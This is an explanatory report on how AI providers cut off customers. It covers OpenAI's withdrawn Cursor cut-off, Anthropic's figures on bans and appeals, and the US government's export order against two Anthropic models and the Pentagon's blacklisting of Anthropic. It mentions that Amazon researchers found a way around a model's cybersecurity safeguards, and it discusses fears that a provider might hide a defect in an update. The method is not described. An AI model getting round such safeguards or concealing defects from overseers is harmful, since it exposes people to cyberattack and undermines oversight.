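Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, let its users choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI. In June 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed to buy the startup behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares, Shah and Kalia of Reuters reported. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, and two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November.

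In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI explained that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It cited the past conduct of Musk's companies. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of wrongdoing and praised its team, with whom it had worked for nearly four years. But it also felt a greater responsibility for how customers used Astra, its upcoming model, and would not supply it to Cursor.

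The contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control, meaning a new owner. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided. It also explained that developers could keep using its models inside Cursor by entering their own API keys and paying OpenAI's normal prices, or by installing Codex as an extension. This shows that OpenAI had no objection to the developers, which fits its stated concern about SpaceX. But the advice also fits a commercial motive, since developers who followed it would become OpenAI's direct customers.

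The market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision made access to models "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex, which competes with Cursor. Within hours of the notice, OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced that it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to the Reuters report in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). Musk responded, "I couldn't care less," but Cursor co-founder Michael Truell was already talking to OpenAI about a solution.

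The cut-off never took effect. On 12 November, OpenAI extended the deadline, and AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced no new end date. OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on a new contract on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contract gives the renamed tool the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and adds protections covering how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs.

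The new protections lend some support to OpenAI's account of its motives, because they address the problem it had named, but OpenAI may also have used the threat to get better terms. During the three-month notice period, developers could prepare to switch, and the two companies had time to find an arrangement that made the cut-off unnecessary. Belo and the subscribers who complained about Google had no such period. SpaceX also had something to bargain with, which a small operator usually doesn't.

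### Customers in the wrong place

AI companies also cut off customers because of where they are. Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location among its reasons for a ban. Such a rule excludes people even if they use the model harmlessly, and they can't regain access by changing how they use it. Location rules can also apply to a company's owners, so an office in a supported country can lose access because its parent company is in an unsupported one.

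Providers can easily misjudge a customer's location. In the thread *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, a Google customer lived partly in the European Union and partly in the United States, and had a work computer in the United States. Google's support staff kept bringing up a VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be in another country. The customer may have lost access for a different reason, such as using an outside agent, but anyone who travels and works on a distant computer can look like they are hiding their location. Unlike a charge based on vague "signals", this one is fairly easy to answer if the provider names it, because the customer can send a lease, a tax record or a company registration.

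### Different reasons, same power

A cut-off for safety should depend on the evidence of danger. The provider may need to act before hearing from the customer, so it should be judged mainly on whether it stopped no more than necessary and promptly reviewed its decision in light of the customer's response. Commercial reasons are seldom urgent. A provider that wants to enforce its prices or stop supplying a competitor's tool can usually give notice, and a competition authority might reasonably ask whether it treats customers who aren't rivals the same way. When the reasons are political, it matters who made the rule. The customer may be able to challenge a government order in court, but if the company adopted the rule by itself, there may be no public decision to challenge.

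Providers' standard terms mostly ignore these differences. Anthropic lists repeated misuse, an unsupported location and other breaches of its terms together, and sends everyone it bans to the same appeal form. Google's notice could have applied equally to a customer who had written malware or one who had connected OpenCode. Cursor's individually negotiated contract with OpenAI did have a specific clause on changes of ownership, with a time limit and a notice period, but few customers are in a position to negotiate their own terms.

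Because the provider chooses how to describe its reason, it can be tempted to present a commercial decision as a safety measure, which makes speed and secrecy seem more acceptable. Sometimes both motives are real, as they may have been with Cursor. One way to tell them apart is to see how the provider responds to a safeguard that would prevent the misuse. A provider worried about misuse should accept it, while one that wants to weaken a competitor will probably find another objection.

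If the bookkeeping practice received an email about a violation of the terms, the cause might be forged invoices uploaded by a client, an agent running on the wrong kind of subscription, or a partner logging in while on holiday abroad. The practice could send the client's file to explain the invoices, buy API access for the agent, or send a plane ticket to show that the partner was travelling. Without knowing the cause, it could only deny wrongdoing, and a fraudster could send the same reply.

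## How many accounts are cut off, and how many by mistake?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. Nobody outside the company can tell from these totals how many bans were mistakes. The share could be fewer than one in 200 or more than one in ten, depending on what one assumes about the people who didn't appeal or whose appeals failed.

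### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic (2025) launched its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, and promised to publish periodic figures on bans, appeals and reversals. The table combines Anthropic's first figures, from February 2025, with its updates of August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The percentages are approximate because Anthropic rounds its totals and may decide appeals in a later period than it receives them.

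| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as share of bans | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

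Bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period, and Anthropic published no explanation with the figures. The company's growth may account for much of the rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue also rose about eightfold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, although revenue is only a rough guide to the number of accounts. A change in wording is a less likely cause. Anthropic expanded its description of what can lead to a ban in January 2026, adding breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries, but the same description accompanied the 1.45 million bans of late 2025.

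Growth doesn't explain why appeals became three times as likely to succeed. Perhaps Anthropic's detection got worse, or its reviewers became more careful or more lenient, or a few large errors produced thousands of easy reversals. The totals are consistent with all of these explanations. Anthropic was receiving about 2,200 appeals a day, which helps explain why it warns of slow replies.

### Why the error rate is unknown

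Anthropic reversed about one ban in 850 in late 2025, but the share made by mistake could be higher, because some mistaken bans may never be successfully appealed. A person who used a free account twice a month may not bother to appeal, and a business may already have moved to another provider.

If the success rate of appeals, 3.3 per cent, applied to all 1.45 million bans, Anthropic would have made about 47,000 mistakes, not 1,700. That estimate is also unreliable, and probably too high, because wrongly banned customers are likely to be overrepresented among those who appeal. A company that can't do its work has a strong reason to appeal, while a spammer who opens 500 accounts expects to lose them and has little reason to.

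It could also be too low, because a failed appeal doesn't prove that the ban was correct. The reviewer may have repeated the software's mistake, as Anthropic's staff seem to have done before suspending Belo. Anthropic's totals also don't separate the appeals it rejected from any it hadn't yet answered.

The missing information comes down to two numbers. Let *a* be the share of wrongly banned customers who appeal, and *d* the share of their appeals in which the reviewer recognises the mistake. If *W* is the number of wrongful bans and every reversal corrects one of them, then

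reversals = *W* × *a* × *d*, so *W* = reversals ÷ (*a* × *d*).

Anthropic publishes the reversals but neither *a* nor *d*. The estimate of 47,000 assumes that wrongly banned customers appeal exactly as often as everyone else, 3.6 per cent of the time, and that reviewers catch every mistake. Other guesses are at least as plausible:

| Assumption | Wrongful bans, July–December 2025 | Wrongful bans, January–June 2026 |
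|---|---|---|
| Every wrongly banned customer appeals and wins | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Half appeal, and reviewers catch half of those mistakes | 6,800 | 168,000 |
| The success rate of appeals holds for all bans | 47,000 | 1.2 million |
| One in ten appeal, and reviewers catch a quarter of those mistakes | 68,000 | 1.7 million |

None of these rows is a measurement. Even the first is not quite a minimum, because Anthropic may have given a second chance to some customers who did break a rule. But a count of successful appeals would presumably leave out any accounts that Anthropic restored on its own initiative, as it may have done with Belo's.

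A single error rate for all accounts would also be of limited use to an operator. Many banned accounts are probably throwaways that fraudsters open in bulk, although Anthropic publishes no breakdown. Suppose that 1.4 million of the 1.45 million bans hit throwaways, all correctly, and that the other 50,000 hit real customers, 5,000 of them by mistake. The overall error rate would be about 0.3 per cent, but the rate for real customers would be 10 per cent. If Anthropic banned twice as many throwaways, the overall rate would fall by almost half, with no change in the rate for real customers.

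Some of those who break Anthropic's rules are paying customers rather than users of throwaway accounts. In a November 2026 filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic estimated that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, EconoTimes reports. That is roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion. Anthropic warned in the filing that stricter enforcement could reduce future revenue, so it had presumably not cut off all of these customers. Some could therefore be cut off later, and wrongly cutting off a customer who spends heavily would be expensive for both sides.

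Social media companies reverse a much larger share of appealed decisions. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users in the EU appealed internally. The difference doesn't show that Anthropic is more accurate. Anthropic may just be less willing to reverse its decisions, and most disputes about a single post are probably easier to settle than disputes about an account's whole history.

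Outside reviewers can reach different conclusions from a company's own staff. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin that hears complaints about social media, ruled for the user in more than three-quarters of its first roughly 1,500 decisions, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. People who take a complaint that far aren't typical users, so this isn't the platforms' error rate. Suspensions are particularly hard for the body to judge. In the vast majority of account cases, platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content it needed for an independent review, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

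### What other companies count

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no headline totals for closed accounts, appeals or reversals. It does report government requests for user data, which rose from 309 in the second half of 2025 to 794 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI also publishes data on content moderation in the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that warnings count as suspensions in that data, so someone who was warned but kept access could be counted with those who lost it.

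These EU data also omit the products that most agents use. OpenAI's cover letter lists ChatGPT, its search feature, its catalogue of custom chatbots, its developer forum and the video generator Sora, but not the API or Codex. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only parts of Claude.ai, its chat service. A bookkeeping agent that calls either company's models through an API would probably not appear in these data if it lost access.

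Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2025 gives more detail on how the company decides. Cloudflare automatically handled 89 per cent of reports of phishing (fake pages that steal passwords) on sites it hosts, up from 62 per cent in the previous half-year. The median time to act was under an hour for these reports and 154 hours for the rest, including the time Cloudflare gives customers to respond. Cloudflare received 840 appeals or counter-notices in phishing cases but does not give their outcomes, so its figures are no better than Anthropic's for estimating mistakes.

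Cloudflare's totals also depend heavily on its definitions. It reports no "voluntary terminations" in 2025, but it uses that category for rare, well-publicised decisions like the one about Kiwi Farms. In a note beneath its figures on hosted content, it discloses that automated systems ended storage services for 59,843 accounts related to others it had investigated, mostly in connection with copyright. Readers who saw only the zero would badly underestimate how often Cloudflare cuts off customers without a court order.

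*Public Data*, from the campaign site No AI Lockout, cites a November 2025 announcement that Google had reduced incorrect suspensions of advertising accounts by more than 80 per cent and was resolving 99 per cent of appeals within 24 hours. Without a starting number, customers can't tell how many mistakes remain. But Google couldn't have calculated the reduction without some estimate of how many suspensions were incorrect, and a model provider could publish a similar estimate.

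A government request for user data is different from a request to close an account. Anthropic reported 29 requests to provide or preserve user data in the second half of 2025, but its report has no category for requests to cut someone off. OpenAI states that it received no orders from EU member states under the relevant reporting rule in 2025. Cloudflare does count orders to restrict service. One US court order led it to end services for five accounts, and foreign orders led it to block almost 2,800 domains within particular countries. This count could still leave out informal pressure, such as when Senate staff called Amazon about WikiLeaks without issuing an order.

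### What operators of agents need to know

The Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard that civil-society groups and academics wrote for online content moderation, already cover some of the missing figures. They call on companies to break down suspensions by the rule involved, report successful appeals, and disclose government involvement. They also include the number of accounts a company restored without an appeal, which would have been useful after OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June 2026.

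Operators of agents would also need providers to count suspensions of whole organisations separately, because one decision can stop every agent a company runs. It is unclear from Anthropic's total whether Belo would count as one ban or more than 60. The total also counts a new spam account the same as an API account on which forty businesses depend. A provider that also sells its models through cloud companies should say whether its figures include those customers.

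Providers should separately report how many accounts they cut off for malware, unpaid bills and logins from the wrong country, because a combined total doesn't help an operator decide which precautions to take. They should also publish how many bans they made without human review, and how often automated and human decisions were reversed. Similar reversal rates would suggest that human review adds little, though the human reviewers might also be getting harder cases.

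For an agent, the time until access returns can matter as much as the decision. A median alone could hide the worst cases. If a provider restored most wrongly suspended accounts within two hours but took three weeks to restore the slowest tenth, the median would be two hours or less, even if some businesses missed a payroll while they waited. A better report would give both the median and the time for the slowest tenth, measured from the suspension rather than the appeal.

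Finally, a provider should disclose how many cut-offs followed a request from a government or a competitor. The government count should include phone calls and informal letters as well as orders. Competitors can report real abuse, but they also benefit if the customer goes offline. Publishing the number of complaints from competitors and the share upheld would help outsiders see whether competitors were misusing the process.

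### Would the details help abusers?

Providers can reasonably object that fraudsters would study these figures too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophisticated attackers continually test Anthropic's safeguards and look for ways around them. If a provider published the weekly number of bans for each detection method, a fraudster could change tactics one week and check the next whether the number had fallen.

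Half-yearly totals for broad categories such as fraud, malware and unsupported locations would reveal much less. A fraudster couldn't learn from them which signal had exposed an account or how close another account was to being caught. Anthropic's misuse report contains detailed case studies of how attackers used Claude, so the company evidently thinks it can explain a good deal about abuse without revealing too much.

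Publishing an exact number might expose an investigation if the number is small, such as a single government request for a cut-off in six months. Reports on national security requests deal with this by using ranges and delays. Anthropic, for example, reports that it received between 0 and 99 such requests in 2024, and publishes these figures after a one-year delay. Ranges that wide would hide most of what an operator wants to know, but they could be used only for the most sensitive categories.

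An outside audit could measure the error rate without publishing any case. An auditor would draw a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed, and review the evidence in confidence. If 60 of 2,000 bans were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 3 per cent, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. The auditor should sample paying organisations separately, because throwaway accounts could otherwise make up most of the sample, and should hear from some of the customers as well as the provider.

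The auditor would also have to read some private conversations, which would require strict confidentiality and perhaps the removal of names. But without that access, the auditor would have the same problem as Appeals Centre Europe, which often can't check a suspension because the platform hasn't supplied the content.

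## What happened when the US government tried to decide who gets a model?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone for almost three weeks. That dispute was about whether the government could stop a provider from serving its customers. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the armed forces use its models for every lawful purpose, a dispute over whether a provider could limit the government's use of a model.

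### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

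The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

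Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an operator whose agent ran on Fable 5 could have switched it to an older model that evening, though someone would have had to check that the agent still worked properly. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model in use for a year would have done much more damage.

A know-your-customer check would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but it wouldn't have helped a bookkeeping practice in Britain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations also define companies incorporated abroad as foreign nationals. It is also unclear whose nationality counts when an agent uses the model. An American practice might have a Canadian employee who reviews the agent's work and a client in Mexico who receives its emails. The law firm Greenberg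 Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it the next day.

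The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic promised to let the government test important new models and their safeguards before release, to report serious weaknesses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests during routine programming and passes them to an older model, so some customers got back a slightly less useful product.

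### How dangerous was the weakness?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order, which the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said the warning came from a credible partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted, and that the weakness allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. In his account, the government imposed the order reluctantly, after Anthropic had put keeping its consumer product on sale ahead of safety.

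Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow bypass, which revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It also warned that if a weakness like this were enough to recall a model, no provider could release a new one, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. Anthropic spent two weeks studying Amazon's report with the government, then said that every model it tested could reproduce the report's most worrying result, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, taking Fable 5 away from foreigners didn't deprive a foreign attacker of anything.

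These were Anthropic's own tests, and the government has not published its evidence. A bypass that produced minor findings for one team might produce more serious ones for a more skilled team, and the government could reasonably want to act before anyone had shown that this was possible. However, Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

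A new filter was enough to bring Fable 5 back, which fits both Sacks's claim that the government had only wanted a fix and Anthropic's claim that there was little to fix. Sacks's account is harder to reconcile with the order's inclusion of Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to organisations that Anthropic had chosen. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards doesn't explain why the order covered both models.

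### Is using a model remotely an export?

Commerce issued the order as an "is informed" letter, in which its export-control bureau, BIS, privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS can send such a letter without first proposing a rule and inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China. A chip export is easy to identify because someone ships an object across a border, whereas Anthropic's customers sent text to a model and received text back.

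Some of those customers were foreigners living in the United States, so Commerce also needed the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as exporting it to that person's country. For example, an engineer in Texas who gives a controlled chip design to a Brazilian colleague in the same office counts as exporting it to Brazil. Applying the rule to these customers requires treating a model's answer as a release of the model itself, which is doubtful.

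Three days after the order, when its text was still secret, Rozenshtein wrote that the government had a legal framework that was at least plausible on its face, unlike in its dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon. But he thought how plausible depended on what Commerce was controlling. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, are the clearest example of technology, but customers who use an API never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to repair the safeguards.

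Commerce could instead argue that some of a model's outputs count as technology, because they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items such as tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein found this arguable, but Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was in dispute, before it could ban all foreign use because of a few dangerous outputs. He thought it far from clear that remote use was itself an export.

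The Harvard Law Review essay, which draws on the text of the letter that Bloomberg published on 16 June, is more sceptical. Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreign nationals of every country. It also named the models as the controlled items and did not mention outputs, so it could not easily fall back on the argument that Rozenshtein found more promising.

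The essay's main objection is about the word "release". In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers, but not its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on a huge number of those answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign companies of this practice, which is called distillation.

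The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code and convert it into object code that a computer can run. An expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. Handing over a program therefore isn't a release, even though the recipient might reconstruct its source code. By the same reasoning, answering a question probably isn't a release just because the user might distill the model from its answers. The comparison is good, although it would be weaker if distillation proved much easier than reconstructing source code.

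BIS's own history also counts against the order. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the customer received no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology, but the bill was still pending at the end of June. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.

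The Harvard Law Review essay considers whether the government could have used economic sanctions instead. The Treasury has already extended sanctions to some cloud services for Russia, but the sanctions statute bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

Rozenshtein and the essay disagree less than "plausible" and "doubtful" suggest, because neither found clear authority for barring every foreigner from every use of a model. Mayer Brown did think the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. That could support an order against users in China and Russia, but hardly one that also covered, for example, a Canadian accountant.

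Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform". That is a strong claim, since the model had been on sale for only three days. Legion also argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with little to cancel. No ruling on the order seems to have followed, so operators still don't know whether Commerce can do the same thing again.

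### A request instead of an order

On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its next generation of models, GPT-5.6, to a small group of trusted partners. Before the launch, it had shown the government what the models could do and told it about the partners' participation. OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step" and expected a broader release within weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the government's request.

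OpenAI linked its decision to Executive Order 14409, which the White House had released on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order created a voluntary arrangement for AI companies and the government to cooperate on releasing the most advanced models. OpenAI hoped its limited release would help turn the arrangement into a repeatable process.

Delaying a model is less disruptive than recalling one, since nobody loses a tool they already use. But OpenAI's consent was probably not entirely free, because two weeks earlier Commerce had taken a competitor's best models off the market after what Sacks described as a refusal to cooperate. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 also had less to challenge than Legion did, because OpenAI had made the decision at the government's request. The same problem arose when Amazon removed WikiLeaks after a call from Senate staff.

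In November the government restricted remote computing in a more conventional way. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a rule that requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Such data centres had let Chinese AI developers use chips abroad that they could not import. The rule may still cut off a Chinese customer's access to computers, but it does so by controlling chips, which are clearly exportable goods. It also covers a whole category of data centres, whereas the June letter applied to one company.

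### The Pentagon's blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

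That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

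On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without its restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first time an American company had been designated, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

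Many government employees lost access to Claude within days. The federal personnel office blocked it immediately, State Department staff received an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. The Pentagon, which had raised the alarm, gave itself up to six months to replace Claude.

### Can a provider's influence be a security risk?

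Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum to justify the designation. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the armed forces had crossed one of its limits. Thayer (2026), a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who had filed a court brief on the government's side, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, but his does not depend on Anthropic being hostile. He argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who rely on its product. A commander can't easily plan an operation around a tool that might stop working when its maker objects.

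The Pentagon depended on its provider in this way less than most API customers do, if at all. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found it undisputed that Anthropic only supplied the model. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each version before using it, and afterwards Anthropic could not read the military's requests, change the model or shut it down. Anthropic could write its two limits into a contract but had no technical means of enforcing them.

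The government then stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company could hide a defect in a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon decides whether to install a new version, and that many of the military's software suppliers could try to hide something in an update.

Michael made a better argument in a later declaration. He recalled Anthropic's leaders telling him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Even if Anthropic could not switch anything off, waiting for its permission could delay an urgent operation. That is a good reason to choose a different supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. But it doesn't justify making a company that sells boots to the army stop using Claude for its payroll. The government later conceded that Hegseth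 had no statutory authority for that part of his order.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and challenges to actions under one of them could be heard only by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court while the California case continued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process.

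Lin also decided that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk. The statute in her case covers the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this as describing secret attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

The D.C. Circuit considered a 2018 procurement security law. In April it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the problem of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

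The 2018 law uses "otherwise manipulate" where Lin's statute uses "otherwise subvert". According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, much depended on this difference. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. It therefore only had to look at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

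Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had been worried about deception by "nefarious actors". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Other model providers also have usage policies and train the next version of their models. If that kind of influence is enough to make a provider a security risk, its status depends largely on whether officials like its policies.

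The judges in the majority were reluctant to second-guess the military about a technology that is hard to inspect. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits every advanced model, and in the California case the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

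Because the courts applied different statutes, both rulings can stand for now. Lin ruled against the government-wide ban, the boycott by military contractors and the designation under the older law. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon use the 2018 law to exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work on them. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it probably would. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings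 in the executive's favour, a fairly small sample.

### How fair were the government's procedures?

Anthropic's customers had no notice when two models disappeared on a Friday evening in June. Anthropic had some warning, if Sacks was right that the government first asked it to fix the problem. If officials believed that Fable 5 had become a cyberweapon, they had some reason to act before explaining.

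The Pentagon had much less excuse. Anthropic knew in February that Hegseth was threatening to blacklist it, but learned what facts he was relying on only after it had sued. To decide whether this was lawful, Lin weighed the company's interests, the risk of a mistake, and the burden of a better procedure on the government. She found no urgency that justified skipping notice. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract. Lin also pointed out that the D.C. Circuit had recently required notice and a chance to respond for Hesai, which the government had labelled a Chinese military company.

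The government explained itself poorly in both cases. According to Anthropic, the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it. Just Security argued that Commerce could have ended the speculation by describing the threat and what Anthropic had to do about it. Commerce had good reason not to publish instructions for getting around the safeguards, but it could have described the problem in general terms, as Anthropic did. The Pentagon wrote down its reasons, but Michael's memorandum is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the conclusion.

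Anthropic complained on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The two sides then spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's report together. They should have done roughly this at the start. If the government thought the danger was too urgent for that, it could have ordered a short pause and set a date to review the evidence.

The Pentagon's evidence was weaker. Lin concluded that its main fear, of interference during an operation, came from a basic misunderstanding of how Claude worked, which Anthropic could easily have corrected. The statute in her case also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He stated that none was, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered the alternatives. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but it used one from Michael, who was negotiating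 with Anthropic at the time and so was hardly impartial. Other parts of the government seemed unconvinced of the danger, since news reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

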